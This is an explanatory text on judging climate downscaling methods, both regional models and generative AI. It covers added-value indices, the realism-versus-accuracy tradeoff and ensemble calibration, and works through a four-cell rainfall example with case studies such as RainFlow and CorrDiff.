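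Lloyd, Bukovsky and Mearns (2020), in *An analysis of the disagreement about added value by regional climate models*, conclude that the two sides of the debate were largely answering different questions. Racherla and colleagues asked whether the regional model improved large-scale measures of climate change, and found that it mostly didn't. Regional modellers usually ask whether such a model better simulates the average climate and extremes of a past period, and often find that it does. The IPCC also used "added value" in two senses in its 2013 report, first defining it as closeness to observations and then describing regional results as complementary to global ones.

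Bukovsky and Mearns work on regional models and write about them sympathetically, but they concede an important point to the critics. A regional model can get a local process right and still be of no use if the global model has supplied the wrong large-scale weather, a problem Bukovsky calls "useless added value". In simulations of the North American monsoon, for example, a regional model can correctly produce the winds over the Gulf of California, which a coarse model can't resolve, and then fail to produce the monsoon rain because of errors inherited from the global model.

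People disagree partly because they are asking different questions, but also about the facts. Some critics doubt that regional models can simulate local rainfall reliably at all, because the large-scale circulation that drives them is too uncertain. Better definitions will not settle that dispute.

### How much a simple correction achieves

Measurements help more. In 2016, Di Luca, Argüeso and colleagues, in *Quantifying the overall added value of dynamical downscaling*, compared 18 regional simulations of south-east Australia with observations from 1990 to 2009. They defined added value as

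AV = (error of driving data − error of regional model) / (error of driving data + error of regional model)

so that positive values mean the regional model was closer to the observations. They calculated 2,592 values for each of two kinds of error. One was the mean squared error, and the other measured how poorly the spatial pattern matched. The regional models did better than their driving data in 72% of cases for squared error and in 85% for the pattern.

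Most of the benefit was for temperature. For rainfall, the average added value in squared error was slightly negative (about −0.05), although the spatial pattern improved.

The researchers then made the comparison fairer by interpolating between coarse cells, instead of treating each one as a block with a single value, and adjusting the temperature for elevation by 6.5 °C per kilometre. This takes almost no computing. In mountainous areas, it cut the regional models' added value for minimum temperature by 50% in squared error and by 80% in the spatial pattern. Across all the cases, this kind of simple processing could provide about half of the improvement in spatial patterns.

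So the added detail was mostly real, but a thermometer, a terrain map and a standard formula could have supplied much of it. Researchers who compare any learned downscaler for temperature maps only with raw coarse blocks will likewise credit the network for cooling with elevation, which the formula already captures.

### An index for rainfall, and its special rule

Ciarlo\`, Coppola and colleagues (2020), in *A new spatially distributed added value index for regional climate models*, focused on daily rainfall. At each grid point they sort the days into bins 1 mm wide, and count how many days fall into each bin in the observations (N_O) and in a model (N_M). The model's error is

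D = Σ |N_M − N_O| / Σ N_O

where the sums run over all bins. The added value index is the global model's D minus the regional model's D, so a positive index favours the regional model. The index ignores which day the rain fell on, which makes it a test of the statistics and suits climate simulations.

The index has an unusual rule for bins that one model misses entirely. Suppose two observed days fall in the bin for 60 mm, the global model has none there and the regional model has 20. The global model is wrong by 2 days and the regional model by 18, so the bin would count heavily against the regional model. The rule sets the regional model's error to zero because it produced events that were observed and that the global model missed. The rule also applies in reverse, but the global model rarely has events in a bin where the regional model has none. Ciarlo\` and colleagues acknowledge that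 the rule is a subjective choice.

The study applied the index to 55 European simulations with cells of about 12.5 km, and to simulations of eight other parts of the world. The regional models added value almost everywhere in Europe, especially in mountains and along coasts, and most of all in the wettest 1% of the distribution. The special rule matters most for these rare, heavy falls, so it must account for some of the advantage there, but probably not all of it. The regional models' overall rainfall distributions followed the observed ones quite well, while the global models had too many days of light rain and too few of heavy rain.

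In parts of Russia and Africa where rain gauges are sparse, the regional models appeared to do worse than the global model. Ciarlo\` and colleagues attribute this largely to the observations, because averaging over a few distant gauges smooths out the extremes and so favours the smoother global model. That is plausible, but it means nobody can tell whether the fine detail in those places is right.

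### Benestad's critique

The same arguments are now being made about learned downscaling. In *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, Benestad (2026), a specialist in traditional statistical downscaling at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, warns against assuming that AI's success in other fields will carry over to downscaling.

One complaint is that researchers use "downscaling" for three different operations. Interpolation puts the coarse values on a finer grid. Bias adjustment makes the statistics of a model's output resemble those of observations. Downscaling, in the strict sense, uses known links between local conditions and the large-scale conditions that global models simulate well. A network that sharpens a global model's rainfall map cell by cell may rely on scales at which that model has no skill.

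Benestad also distinguishes downscaling weather from downscaling climate. DeepSD, an influential super-resolution network from 2017, was trained on daily weather from 1980 to 2005 and tested on days from 2006 to 2014. Climate projections require predicting how the statistics of the weather will change. Benestad prefers to predict those statistics directly, because the probability of rain at a place is easier to predict than whether it will rain on a particular day. For daily rainfall, the share of days with rain and the average amount on those days can be enough. Each depends on about seven large-scale patterns, whereas neural networks for rainfall can have a million adjustable parameters.

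The third complaint is about baselines. According to Benestad, researchers often compare AI with a poor or randomly chosen statistical method, a "straw man" that is easy to beat. They also tend to compare them on the present climate, where a network with many parameters has an advantage that may disappear in a warmer climate.

The paper is a critical review with no new head-to-head test, so it doesn't show that the best statistical methods would perform better. It also gives no count of studies that used weak baselines. Benestad contrasts imperfect data with mathematics, which is true everywhere and at all times. But a statistical method with only two target quantities still estimates relationships from past data, and those relationships can change too. Benestad supports some uses of AI, including emulators of regional models, as long as their training data include simulations of the future.

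### What the builders of generative models can answer

The developers of generative downscalers were not replying to Benestad in the papers discussed here, but their methods bear on each complaint.

Some papers already separate the steps. *DySCo* (2026) describes a system for downscaling extremes in climate projections that first removes bias from the coarse data, then interpolates linearly to the fine grid, and finally uses a diffusion model to sample the difference between the interpolated field and a realistic fine one. Researchers can therefore examine each of Benestad's three operations separately. The complaint about terminology applies better to other work, such as *Beyond Pointwise Error* (2026), which explicitly treats statistical downscaling as an image super-resolution problem, with a coarse image as the input and a fine image as the target.

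Separating the correction of forecast errors from the addition of fine detail matters because the two steps differ so much in difficulty. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) describes a GAN that produces detailed rainfall maps using detailed maps of elevation and coastlines. When its input was real radar data that the researchers had coarsened by a factor of ten, its error was 0.0230 mm per hour on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a probabilistic forecast. When the input was an actual weather forecast, which had its own mistakes, the error was 0.0856 mm per hour. Most of the difficulty came from the forecast rather than the missing resolution.

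Downscaling would be ill-posed even with a perfect global model, because averaging always loses information. The DeepSD paper's description of the task as ill-posed is therefore not a sign that its developers ignored the scale below which global models are unreliable, as Benestad infers.

Diffusion models sample from the conditional distribution, which addresses Benestad's objection that methods trained on daily weather drift towards the average and miss extremes, but they need careful training. The basic version of Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues' diffusion model missed the lowest pressures and strongest winds of Hurricane Idalia in 2023. After additional training with much stronger noise, the model's distributions closely matched those of the physics-based forecasts, though its peak winds were slightly too weak.

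The complaint that learned downscaling is tested against weak baselines is the hardest to answer. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues compared their model with its coarse input and with a physics-based forecast at 30 km resolution. A coarse forecast does badly at a mountain weather station partly because it has the wrong elevation, so a simple elevation correction might have achieved some of the same improvement. Some comparisons include stronger baselines, such as the emulators Legasa and colleagues tested over France, which produce a single prediction.

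### A test for claims of added value

A claim that downscaling adds value is incomplete unless it specifies the baseline, the quantity and the scale. The baseline should be the best simple alternative, which for temperature means at least interpolation with an elevation correction. The quantity should be the one the user needs, because a model can improve the average without improving the extremes, or the pattern of rainfall without improving the amounts.

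A rain gauge samples less than one square metre, as Benestad noted in a 2016 blog post, *Do regional climate models add value compared to global models?*, while most regional models predict an average over about 100 square kilometres. A model can therefore disagree with a gauge and still be right about its own grid cell. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026) calls a fine map coherent if it averages back to the coarse values. Coherence isn't enough to show that the fine detail is right, since all four storm maps in the four-cell example are coherent.

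Košťál, Kordík and Podsztavek (2025), in *Downscaling climate projections to 1 km with single-image super resolution*, provide a good case for trying out the test. They trained several networks on a 1 km temperature map of parts of Germany, Czechia and Poland, and used them to sharpen a regional climate model's output from about 12.5 km. They then compared the results with measurements from 403 weather stations between 2003 and 2012. These are the errors for the raw model, two kinds of interpolation and the network with the lowest error in annual temperature, SwinIR:

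| Method | Annual mean temperature (K) | Heating degree days (K days) | Cooling degree days (K days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw regional model | 0.88 | 261.0 | 31.3 |
| Bilinear interpolation | 0.88 | 265.4 | 30.2 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 0.87 | 260.3 | 30.3 |
| SwinIR | 0.77 | 227.9 | 31.0 |

Degree days add up how far the temperature is below or above a threshold, and indicate how much energy people need for heating or cooling. SwinIR was about 11% better than bicubic interpolation for annual temperature and 12% better for heating degree days, but slightly worse for cooling degree days, which depend on hot days.

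The advantage had looked much larger in an idealised test, where the networks restored a 1 km map that the researchers had coarsened. SwinIR's typical error was 0.032 K, while that of bicubic interpolation was eight times as large, at 0.260 K. The idealised test used daily values on a grid and the other used annual values at stations, but much of the difference in SwinIR's advantage must come from errors in the regional model that no sharpening can remove.

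Košťál and colleagues point out that their maps contain far more local structure than the raw model's, and that their evaluation does not capture the value of that structure. At the 403 stations, the maps are better on average, but the station data do not show whether the patterns between stations are right.

The baseline is the weakest part of the claim. The comparison doesn't include interpolation with an elevation correction, and the networks had no elevation map either. If temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of elevation, a station 100 m above or below the average height of its 12.5 km cell differs from the cell's temperature by 0.65 °C. The network beat bicubic interpolation by 0.10 °C, so interpolation with a simple correction from a terrain map might have matched it.

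## Matching the statistics versus matching the actual case

Most of the tests described so far score a map by how close it is to the measured value at each place. These tests favour smooth maps over realistic ones, even when the realistic maps come from a perfect model. We can calculate the size of this advantage by hand in the four-cell example, where a single 40 mm storm is equally likely to fall on A, B, C or D.

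### Scoring the four-cell example

Suppose the storm fell on A. The smooth map has 10 mm in every cell, so it is 30 mm too low in A and 10 mm too high in each of the others. Its mean squared error is (30² + 10² + 10² + 10²) / 4 = 300, and it would be the same if the storm had fallen in any of the other cells.

A sampled map puts the storm over the right cell one time in four, and its error is then zero. The other three times, it puts the storm over the wrong cell, so two cells are each off by 40 mm and the error is (40² + 40²) / 4 = 800. The average error is ¾ × 800 = 600, double that of the smooth map.

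The ranking reverses if the planner needs to know how often a cell gets more than 30 mm, which might be enough to flood a valley. The true frequency is one day in four. Sampled maps collected over many days match that frequency, while the smooth map never shows more than 10 mm anywhere.

| Map | Mean squared error | Days on which a given cell exceeds 30 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 25% |
| Smooth map | 300 | 0% |
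| No rain anywhere | 400 | 0% |
| One sampled map | 600 | 25% |

In the third row, a map with no rain scores better than a sample from exactly the right distribution, even though 40 mm certainly fell somewhere that day.

### The double penalty

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a forecast with the right storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the real storm and again for predicting a false one. Forecasters call this the double penalty. A forecast of no storm is penalized only for the miss. Squared error also ignores distance, so a storm forecast one cell away from its true position is penalized as much as one at the far end of the map.

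The penalty does more harm when squared error is the training objective, because the network learns to avoid it by flattening its output. Subich and colleagues demonstrate this with a single variable. Suppose the true value varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast varies with a standard deviation of σ and has a correlation of ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

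σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather (σ = 1) has an error of 1. So does a forecast that gives the long-term average every day (σ = 0). The best score, 0.75, goes to a forecast with half the real variability. The less predictable a feature is, the more a network gains by shrinking it, and small features are usually the least predictable.

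Real networks behave this way. Subich and colleagues studied GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather, during its training. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the strength of the forecast patterns closely tracked their correlation with the truth, as the formula predicts. They then changed the training objective to penalise errors in the amount of variation separately from errors in position, so the network no longer gains by flattening patterns it can't place. After further training with this objective, GraphCast produced sharp forecasts and better predicted tropical cyclone strength and extreme winds. It still returned only one forecast for each starting state, so a user would not learn where else a storm might go.

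### Why realism costs accuracy

The factor of two is not peculiar to four cells. Let X be the true fine map, Y the coarse input, X\* the conditional mean and X̂ the output of any method that receives only Y. Then

E‖X − X̂‖² = E‖X − X\*‖² + E‖X̂ − X\*‖²

where E means the average over all cases. The cross term disappears because, once Y is fixed, the output has no further connection with the truth, and the truth's deviations from its conditional mean average to zero. The first term on the right is the smooth map's error, which no method can avoid. The second is the extra error from departing from the smooth map. A perfect sampler draws X̂ from the same distribution as X, so the two terms are equal and the total is double.

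*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that realism and accuracy conflict under any error measure. It defines distortion as the average difference between the output and the original image, and perceptual quality as how closely the distribution of outputs matches the distribution of real images, whether or not each output resembles its own original. One measure of perceptual quality is how often an ideal judge could tell an output from a real image. In the rainfall example, the judge would identify every smooth map but do no better than chance with sampled maps.

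Blau and Michaeli's central result is that some combinations of accuracy and realism are impossible for any method. Close to the limit, a developer can improve one only by giving up some of the other. They also showed that no measure can reliably fix blurry images, which people had often blamed on squared error and hoped to solve with a better measure. Even if minimising a measure happens to produce realistic outputs for one kind of data, an arbitrarily small change in the data can spoil the result.

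Choosing the single most probable image avoids blur but can erase real features. One example uses a picture made of 100 small squares, each holding a handwritten digit or, about one time in eleven, nothing. When the picture was restored after noise had been added, the conditional mean was blurry. The most probable image was sharp, but as the noise increased, more and more of its squares were blank, until the share of blanks was far above one in eleven.

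Blau and Michaeli also point out that a program can have perfect perceptual quality, or realism, with no accuracy, for example by ignoring its input and returning a random real photograph.

### The price of each degree of realism

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact shape of the limit for one choice of measures. They measure accuracy by mean squared error and realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. To calculate this distance, pair the outputs with real maps in whatever way makes the partners most alike, and take the root mean square difference between partners. The lowest error that any method can reach is then

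D(P) = D\* + (max(P\* − P, 0))²

The terms are:

- P is the largest distance that the user will accept between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of real maps. At P = 0 the two distributions must be identical.
- D(P) is the lowest mean squared error possible under that limit.
- D\* is the mean squared error of the conditional mean, which is the lowest possible under any limit.
- P\* is the distance between the distribution of conditional-mean maps and the distribution of real maps. In other words, it is how unrealistic the most accurate method is.
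- max(P\* − P, 0) is the amount of realism that the method must add to the conditional mean. It is zero if the user accepts a distance of P\* or more.

For the four cells, D\* is 300. Every real map differs from the smooth map by a mean square of 300, so P\* is √300, or about 17.3 mm. D(0) is therefore 300 + 300 = 600.

Freirich and colleagues also proved that the best compromises are weighted averages of the two extremes. Averaging the smooth map with a sampled storm over C gives 5, 5, 25 and 5 mm. This map is halfway to full realism, and its error rises only from 300 to 375, a quarter of the increase that full realism would bring. But the storm now peaks at 25 mm, below the planner's 30 mm threshold, so the map never predicts a flood in the valley. A compromise can therefore make maps look better on average and still be useless for extremes.

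Sampling from the conditional distribution is often not the most accurate way to be realistic in this sense. In the earlier example with four equally common winds, each wind has its own favoured cell, with a 70% chance of the storm against 10% for each of the others. For a west wind, the conditional mean is 28 mm in A and 4 mm in each of the other cells, with an error of 192. A sampled map has twice that error, 384. But a method that always puts the storm in the favoured cell is right 70% of the time, so its error is 0.3 × 800 = 240. Over all days, it also puts a quarter of the storms in each cell, as in reality, so its Wasserstein distance is zero. The formula gives the same error, since P\*² is 48 and 192 + 48 = 240.

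This is an improvement for restoring a family photograph, but it is worse for a flood planner, because the model now produces a storm over A for every west wind and the 30% chance of a storm elsewhere has disappeared. The formula allows this because it compares distributions pooled over all inputs.

*Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) trains a single generative model with a control value that sets the balance between accuracy and realism, moving the output from the smooth estimate to a sharp one. It proves that the control follows the best possible tradeoff exactly for Gaussian (bell-curve) data, and finds similar behaviour when the model removes noise from photographs of faces. A user therefore cannot judge from the sharpness of such a model's image how much of its detail the evidence determined.

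### Realism and uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, compare outputs with the possible truths separately for each input. Under this stricter standard, always choosing the favoured cell is unrealistic. They also replace squared error with a measure of how unpredictable the error is, called entropy power:

N(X|Y) = e^(2h(X|Y)/d) / (2πe)

Here h(X|Y) is the entropy of the truth given the input, which measures how spread out the possible truths are, and d is the number of values in the image. Entropy power is the variance that Gaussian (bell-curve) noise would need to have the same entropy. Cohen and colleagues call N(X|Y) the inherent uncertainty, because it depends on what the measurement left out and not on the method. They prove that if a method is perfectly realistic, the entropy power of its error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty.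 For Gaussian data, it is exactly twice.

Their simplest example has one unknown number, X, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The measurement Y is X plus noise with variance σ². After the measurement, X still has a variance of σ²/(1 + σ²) around the best estimate. If σ² = 1, the best estimate is half of Y and the remaining variance is 0.5.

A generative method adds random scatter to the best estimate. Its outputs resemble the possible truths only if the scatter also has a variance of 0.5, and then the variance of the error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the variance of X before the measurement. A user who takes one realistic output as the estimate of X is therefore no closer to the truth, on average, than someone who ignores the measurement and guesses zero.

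The doubling applies to the error of an output taken at face value, but a planner who knows that a sampled map is one random draw is no more uncertain about the weather than before.

### The doubling in a real system

*RainFlow* (Meignin, Mallet and Viltard, 2026) provides a good check on the theory because its problem leaves a great deal undetermined. The model estimates rainfall over France at 1 km resolution from satellite images of cloud-top temperature. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns to turn random noise into realistic data along a smooth path. Meignin et al. generated 50 rain maps for each of 1,349 scenes from 2019 and compared them with weather radar and with the output of a network trained to return one smooth estimate.

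The root mean square error was 1.48 mm per hour for the smooth estimate and 1.98 for a single generated map. The ratio of the squared errors is about 1.8, a little below 2 because the generated maps vary slightly too little. Averaging the 50 maps reduced the error to 1.50. A user with the ensemble can therefore get roughly the smooth map by averaging, but someone with only the smooth map cannot recover the realistic ones.

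The generated maps matched the radar's rainfall statistics better than the smooth estimate did. The radar showed 71.4% of the area as dry. A typical generated map was dry over 73.7% and the smooth estimate over only 58.1%, because a conditional mean has some rain wherever rain is possible. The generated maps also reached the highest intensities on the radar, about 300 mm per hour, while the smooth estimate never went much above 100. But a single generated map detected only 60% of the rainy pixels, compared with 88% for the smooth estimate.

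### Three networks in a region they had not seen

In August 2026, Singh and colleagues published a comparison of the main types of network under the same conditions. They trained a U-Net, a GAN and a diffusion model on daily rainfall from the US Central Plains and Northwest, and tested them on the Northeast, where the weather is different, once with 72 km input cells and once with 144 km. They trained each network ten times from different random starting values to distinguish the effects of the method from chance variation in training.

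The U-Net was best at telling whether an individual cell was wet or dry, which fits its training on cell-by-cell error. But with 72 km input, its typical error in the share of each map that was dry was 2.77%, compared with 1.47% for the GAN and 0.67% for the diffusion model. A test of how rainfall on one day relates to rainfall on the next few days showed the same pattern. The U-Net had the smallest typical error at each location, but the GAN and the diffusion model had almost no bias.

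For extremes, the networks differed mainly in rare events above about 150 mm a day. The U-Net made these slightly too rare with 72 km input and consistently underestimated the most intense rain with 144 km input. Among amounts above 20 mm a day, its high values were too low throughout. The GAN stayed closest to the true frequencies. The diffusion model varied the most, and several of its ten trained copies produced heavier rain than any in the target data.

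The power spectrum, which measures how much a map varies at each spatial scale, gave a similar result. All three networks matched the real spectrum at large scales, but the U-Net lost more of the small-scale variation than the GAN and the diffusion model did. Rainfall at neighbouring places was also too similar in the U-Net's maps.

When Singh and colleagues averaged the maps over blocks of about 72 km or more, all three networks agreed almost perfectly with the target. This is less reassuring than it looks. An anonymous referee of the paper pointed out that the experiment partly guarantees the agreement, because the networks receive exact block averages as input. The referee also thought that a plain U-Net was a weak representative of single-answer methods, and that some of its smoothness might come from the lack of terrain data. Singh and colleagues now list both points among the study's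 limitations. They chose an ordinary squared-error objective, although other objectives may suit rainfall better, so the gap between their U-Net and the generative models may be larger than the gap between the best methods of each kind.

### Retraining changes more than resampling

The referee's most important comment was about the ten training runs. The first version of the paper took one output from each of ten trained copies and treated the spread among them as the uncertainty of the generated maps. But generated maps can differ because a single trained model gives different maps for different random numbers, and also because models trained on the same data from different starting values may have learned different distributions.

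Singh and colleagues then measured the variation between repeated outputs from one trained copy and the variation between separately trained copies, and found that the second was consistently larger. Repeated outputs from a single copy agreed well on how often moderate rain occurs and diverged only above about 150 mm a day. Separately trained copies also disagreed at lower amounts, and disagreed more towards the extremes. The texture of the rain was much more stable, so copies that disagree about how often a 150 mm day occurs can produce maps that look equally good.

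A planner who estimates rare floods by drawing ten thousand rainfall maps from one trained model gets a very precise estimate of how often that model produces 150 mm, and could easily mistake this for a precise estimate of how often that much rain really falls. Training several copies of the model takes more computing but reveals at least part of the error. In the comparison, one training run of the diffusion model took about two and a half hours on a single processor, so computing time is a poor reason not to train several copies of a model this size. It may be a better reason for larger systems.

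Using too few denoising steps to generate maps can also distort the extremes. Reducing the steps from the usual 500 to 100 barely changed the diffusion model's results and cut the computing to about a fifth. With 50 steps, the maps still had the right texture, but several copies produced far more intense rain than the target data contained.

### Flood design and evacuation

An engineer sizing a drain in cell A needs to know how often A gets more than 30 mm, not when each storm happens. The smooth map gives a frequency of zero, so a drain sized from it will be too small, despite the map's lower squared error. Samples give the right frequency of 25%, although any one sample is probably wrong for its day.

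Some designs depend on several cells together. Suppose one river drains both A and B. In reality, a single storm drops 40 mm on one cell or the other on half of the days, so the river never gets more than 40 mm. If a model draws each cell separately, with a one-in-four chance of 40 mm, every cell has the right frequency, but the river gets 80 mm on one day in sixteen. An engineer designing for this river needs whole maps that are realistic, so tests of spatial pattern, such as the power spectrum, are useful alongside tests of single cells.

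Someone deciding whether to evacuate needs to know where today's storm will fall. Suppose evacuating a cell counts as a loss of 1 and a flood in an unevacuated cell as a loss of 10. A planner who reads 10 mm everywhere on the smooth map evacuates nobody and loses 10. A planner who trusts one sampled map evacuates one cell and is wrong three times in four, for an average loss of 1 + 7.5 = 8.5. A planner who knows that each cell has a 25% chance of flooding evacuates all four and loses 4.

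If the flood costs only 3 units, doing nothing costs 3 and acting on the sampled map costs 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so the realistic map is worse than no map. A planner who knows the probabilities would correctly do nothing.

So a realistic map can be good evidence for the drain and bad evidence for the evacuation, even if it comes from a perfect model. For an evacuation, the useful product is the probability of heavy rain in each place, calculated from many samples. In *RainFlow*, probabilities from 50 maps usefully located rain above 5 mm per hour within neighbourhoods of about 20 km. The smooth estimate did not usefully locate it at any size that Meignin and colleagues tested, up to about 100 km. Single generated maps needed much larger neighbourhoods than the ensemble did.

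Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy matters most. A radiologist is deciding about one patient, who is not helped if tumours appear in the right proportion of scans overall.

### What a matched histogram or spectrum cannot reveal

Researchers often use two graphs as evidence for generated rain maps. A histogram shows how often each amount of rain occurs, over all places and days. A power spectrum breaks the map into waves of different lengths and shows how strong each wave is, but not where its peaks lie. Moving a storm changes only the positions of the peaks. In the four-cell example, a 40 mm storm has the same histogram and spectrum in any cell.

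A model that puts the storm in cell C every time therefore passes both tests perfectly. An engineer who used it would build a drain in C for floods four times as frequent as the real ones, and no drains in A, B or D. The wind example allows a fuller comparison. In this table, "storm" means more than 30 mm in a cell.

| Model | Mean squared error | Correct histogram and spectrum? | Storm over C, all days (truth: 25%) | Storm over A in a west wind (truth: 70%) |
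|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean for each wind | 192 | No | 0% | 0% |
| Always the cell that the wind favours | 240 | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| Sample for each wind | 384 | Yes | 25% | 70% |
| Random cell, ignoring the wind | 600 | Yes | 25% | 25% |
| Always C | 600 | Yes | 100% | 0% |

Four of the five models pass the histogram and spectrum tests, but only one of those four has the right probabilities. Counting storms separately for each cell identifies the model that always chooses C, but not the model that ignores the wind. That model has learned how often storms hit each cell on average, but not how the probabilities depend on the day's wind. The engineer could safely use it as long as the mix of winds stayed the same. If a warmer climate brought more west winds, A would flood more often, but the model's output would not change.

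Only the last column separates the correct model from all the others. To fill it in, researchers have to sort the test days by something in the input, such as wind direction, and compare the generated rain with the real rain within each group.

Meignin and colleagues did this with the temperature of the cloud tops. Their histograms and spectra had been excellent. The spectrum of the generated rain matched the radar's down to 2 km, but the satellite resolves only about 6 km over France, so the agreement at the finest scales can only reflect realistic texture. They note that a realistic field displaced by tens of kilometres would score equally well on these measures, and that a model could pass without using the satellite image.

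Over most of the temperature range, the generated rain depended on cloud-top temperature as it should, but this failed under the coldest cloud tops, where the most violent storms occur. At about 205 K (−68 °C), the radar showed an average of 12.8 mm per hour, while the two versions of the generative model produced 3.1 and 5.2 and the smooth estimate was 4.7. The generative models produced enough heavy rain overall, but they spread it almost evenly over clouds of all temperatures. This is probably because the coldest clouds are rare over France, so the models had few examples to learn from. Meignin and colleagues found this failure only when they grouped the pixels by temperature.

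## Overconfidence in generated ensembles

An ensemble with the wrong probabilities can lead a planner to a worse decision. In the evacuation example, where evacuating a cell costs 1 and a flood in an unevacuated cell costs 10, a planner who knows the true odds evacuates all four cells at a cost of 4. Suppose the generative model puts half its storms over A and half over B, although real storms hit all four cells equally often. The planner then evacuates only A and B for 2, but half the time the storm hits C or D and costs another 10, so the average cost is 7. Every map in this ensemble looks realistic, and the maps differ from each other, so the planner has no obvious reason to distrust them.

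An ensemble is calibrated if events it gives a 25% probability happen 25% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The A-and-B ensemble is under-dispersed, because its members are too similar and the truth falls outside their range too often. Researchers who check generative downscalers usually find under-dispersion.

### Spread, error and rank

The simplest check compares how far the members are from their own average with how far the truth is from it. *Mind the Residual Gap* defines the spread-to-error ratio, also called the spread-skill ratio, by

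ratio² = E‖Ŷ − m‖² / E‖Y − m‖²

where Ŷ is a generated map, Y is the true map and m is the average of the maps that the model generates for that input. If the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 means under-dispersion. For the A-and-B ensemble, m is 20 mm in A and B and zero elsewhere. The mean squared spread is 200 and the mean squared error is 400, so the ratio is √0.5, or 0.71.

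If the errors follow a bell curve, a user can turn the ratio of spread to error into a hit rate. The range within 1.96 spreads of the average should contain the truth 95% of the time. At a ratio of 0.7 it does so only 83% of the time, and at 0.3 only 44%.

A rank histogram shows whether an ensemble has too little or too much spread. To build one, you sort the n members from lowest to highest for each place and day and note where the truth falls among them. With a calibrated ensemble, the n + 1 possible positions are equally likely, so a histogram over many cases is flat. An under-dispersed ensemble gives a U shape, because the truth is often below the lowest member or above the highest, and an ensemble with too much spread gives a hump. Two of the n + 1 positions are outside the ensemble's range, so the truth falls outside even a calibrated ensemble in 18% of cases with ten members and 6%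 with 32.

On dry days, the true rainfall and most ensemble members can all be zero, so they tie. *RainAtlas* (2026) points out that always giving the truth the lowest rank in a tie produces a false L shape in the rank histogram. Choosing its rank at random from the tied positions avoids the problem.

Calibration can also depend on the area over which the user adds up the rain. *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026) describes a GAN for West Africa with a ratio of 0.92 on its fine grid. The ratio fell to 0.76 for boxes two degrees wide (about 220 km), and 27% of the observations fell outside the members' range. A planner for a large river basin would therefore get a more overconfident forecast than the fine-grid ratio suggests. One of the GAN's training terms slightly penalised spread, so training did not guarantee even the fine-grid ratio.

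### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines accuracy and spread in one number, in the units of the forecast. For one place and day it is

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|

where x is the true value and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term is the average error of a draw, and the second gives credit for spread. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. To compare ensembles of different sizes fairly, Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, average the second term over pairs of different members only.

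The four-cell example shows why the factor is one half. Suppose a storm drops 40 mm on a cell with true probability p, and the forecast gives it probability q. A draw is wrong by 40 mm if exactly one of the draw and the truth is wet, and two draws differ with probability 2q(1 − q). The expected score is therefore

40 × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q − q(1 − q)] = 40 × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The second part of the expected score doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if q = p, so a forecaster scores best on average by giving the true probability. With any factor other than one half, a forecaster could do better by exaggerating or hiding the uncertainty.

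Here p is one quarter, so a calibrated ensemble scores 40 × 3/16 = 7.5 mm in every cell. These are the average scores over the four cells:

| Forecast | CRPS (mm) | Spread-to-error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ensemble | 7.5 | 1 |
| Storms over A and B only | 10 | 0.71 |
| No rain anywhere | 10 | 0 |
| Smooth map, 10 mm in each cell | 15 | 0 |
| Storm always over the same cell | 15 | 0 |

Only the calibrated ensemble scores better than a forecast of no rain. The overconfident ensemble ties with that forecast, and the smooth map and the single storm both score worse.

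Researchers usually calculate CRPS cell by cell, so the spatial pattern needs a separate test. A model that draws each cell independently, with a one-in-four chance of 40 mm, also scores 7.5, although about a third of its maps have no storm.

### CorrDiff over Taiwan

CorrDiff is a good case study because *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* reports accuracy, CRPS and calibration for the same test. The model takes a 36 × 36 grid of weather data at 25 km resolution and generates a 448 × 448 grid at 2 km with temperature, two wind components and radar reflectivity, which indicates how heavy the rain is. Radar reflectivity is not in the input, so the model has to infer it from the other variables.

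Mardani and colleagues, who built the model, first tried a diffusion model on its own, but it learned slowly and produced incoherent maps. They then split the task into two steps. A U-Net predicts the conditional mean by regression, and a diffusion model then samples the residual, which is the true map minus the U-Net's prediction. The residual varies less than the true map because the U-Net has already removed the variation that the input explains, so the diffusion model has less to learn.

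They trained on hourly data from 2018 to 2020 and tested on 205 randomly chosen times in 2021, with 32 members for each. The table gives the mean absolute error and the CRPS:

| Forecast | Radar (dBZ) | Temperature (K) | Eastward wind (m/s) | Northward wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net alone, error | 2.51 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| CorrDiff ensemble mean, error | 2.54 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
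| CorrDiff ensemble, CRPS | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

For radar, the average of 32 generated maps was slightly less accurate than the result without the diffusion step. But the ensemble's CRPS was much lower than the U-Net's (1.90 versus 2.51), and the ensemble beat the U-Net at all 205 times tested.

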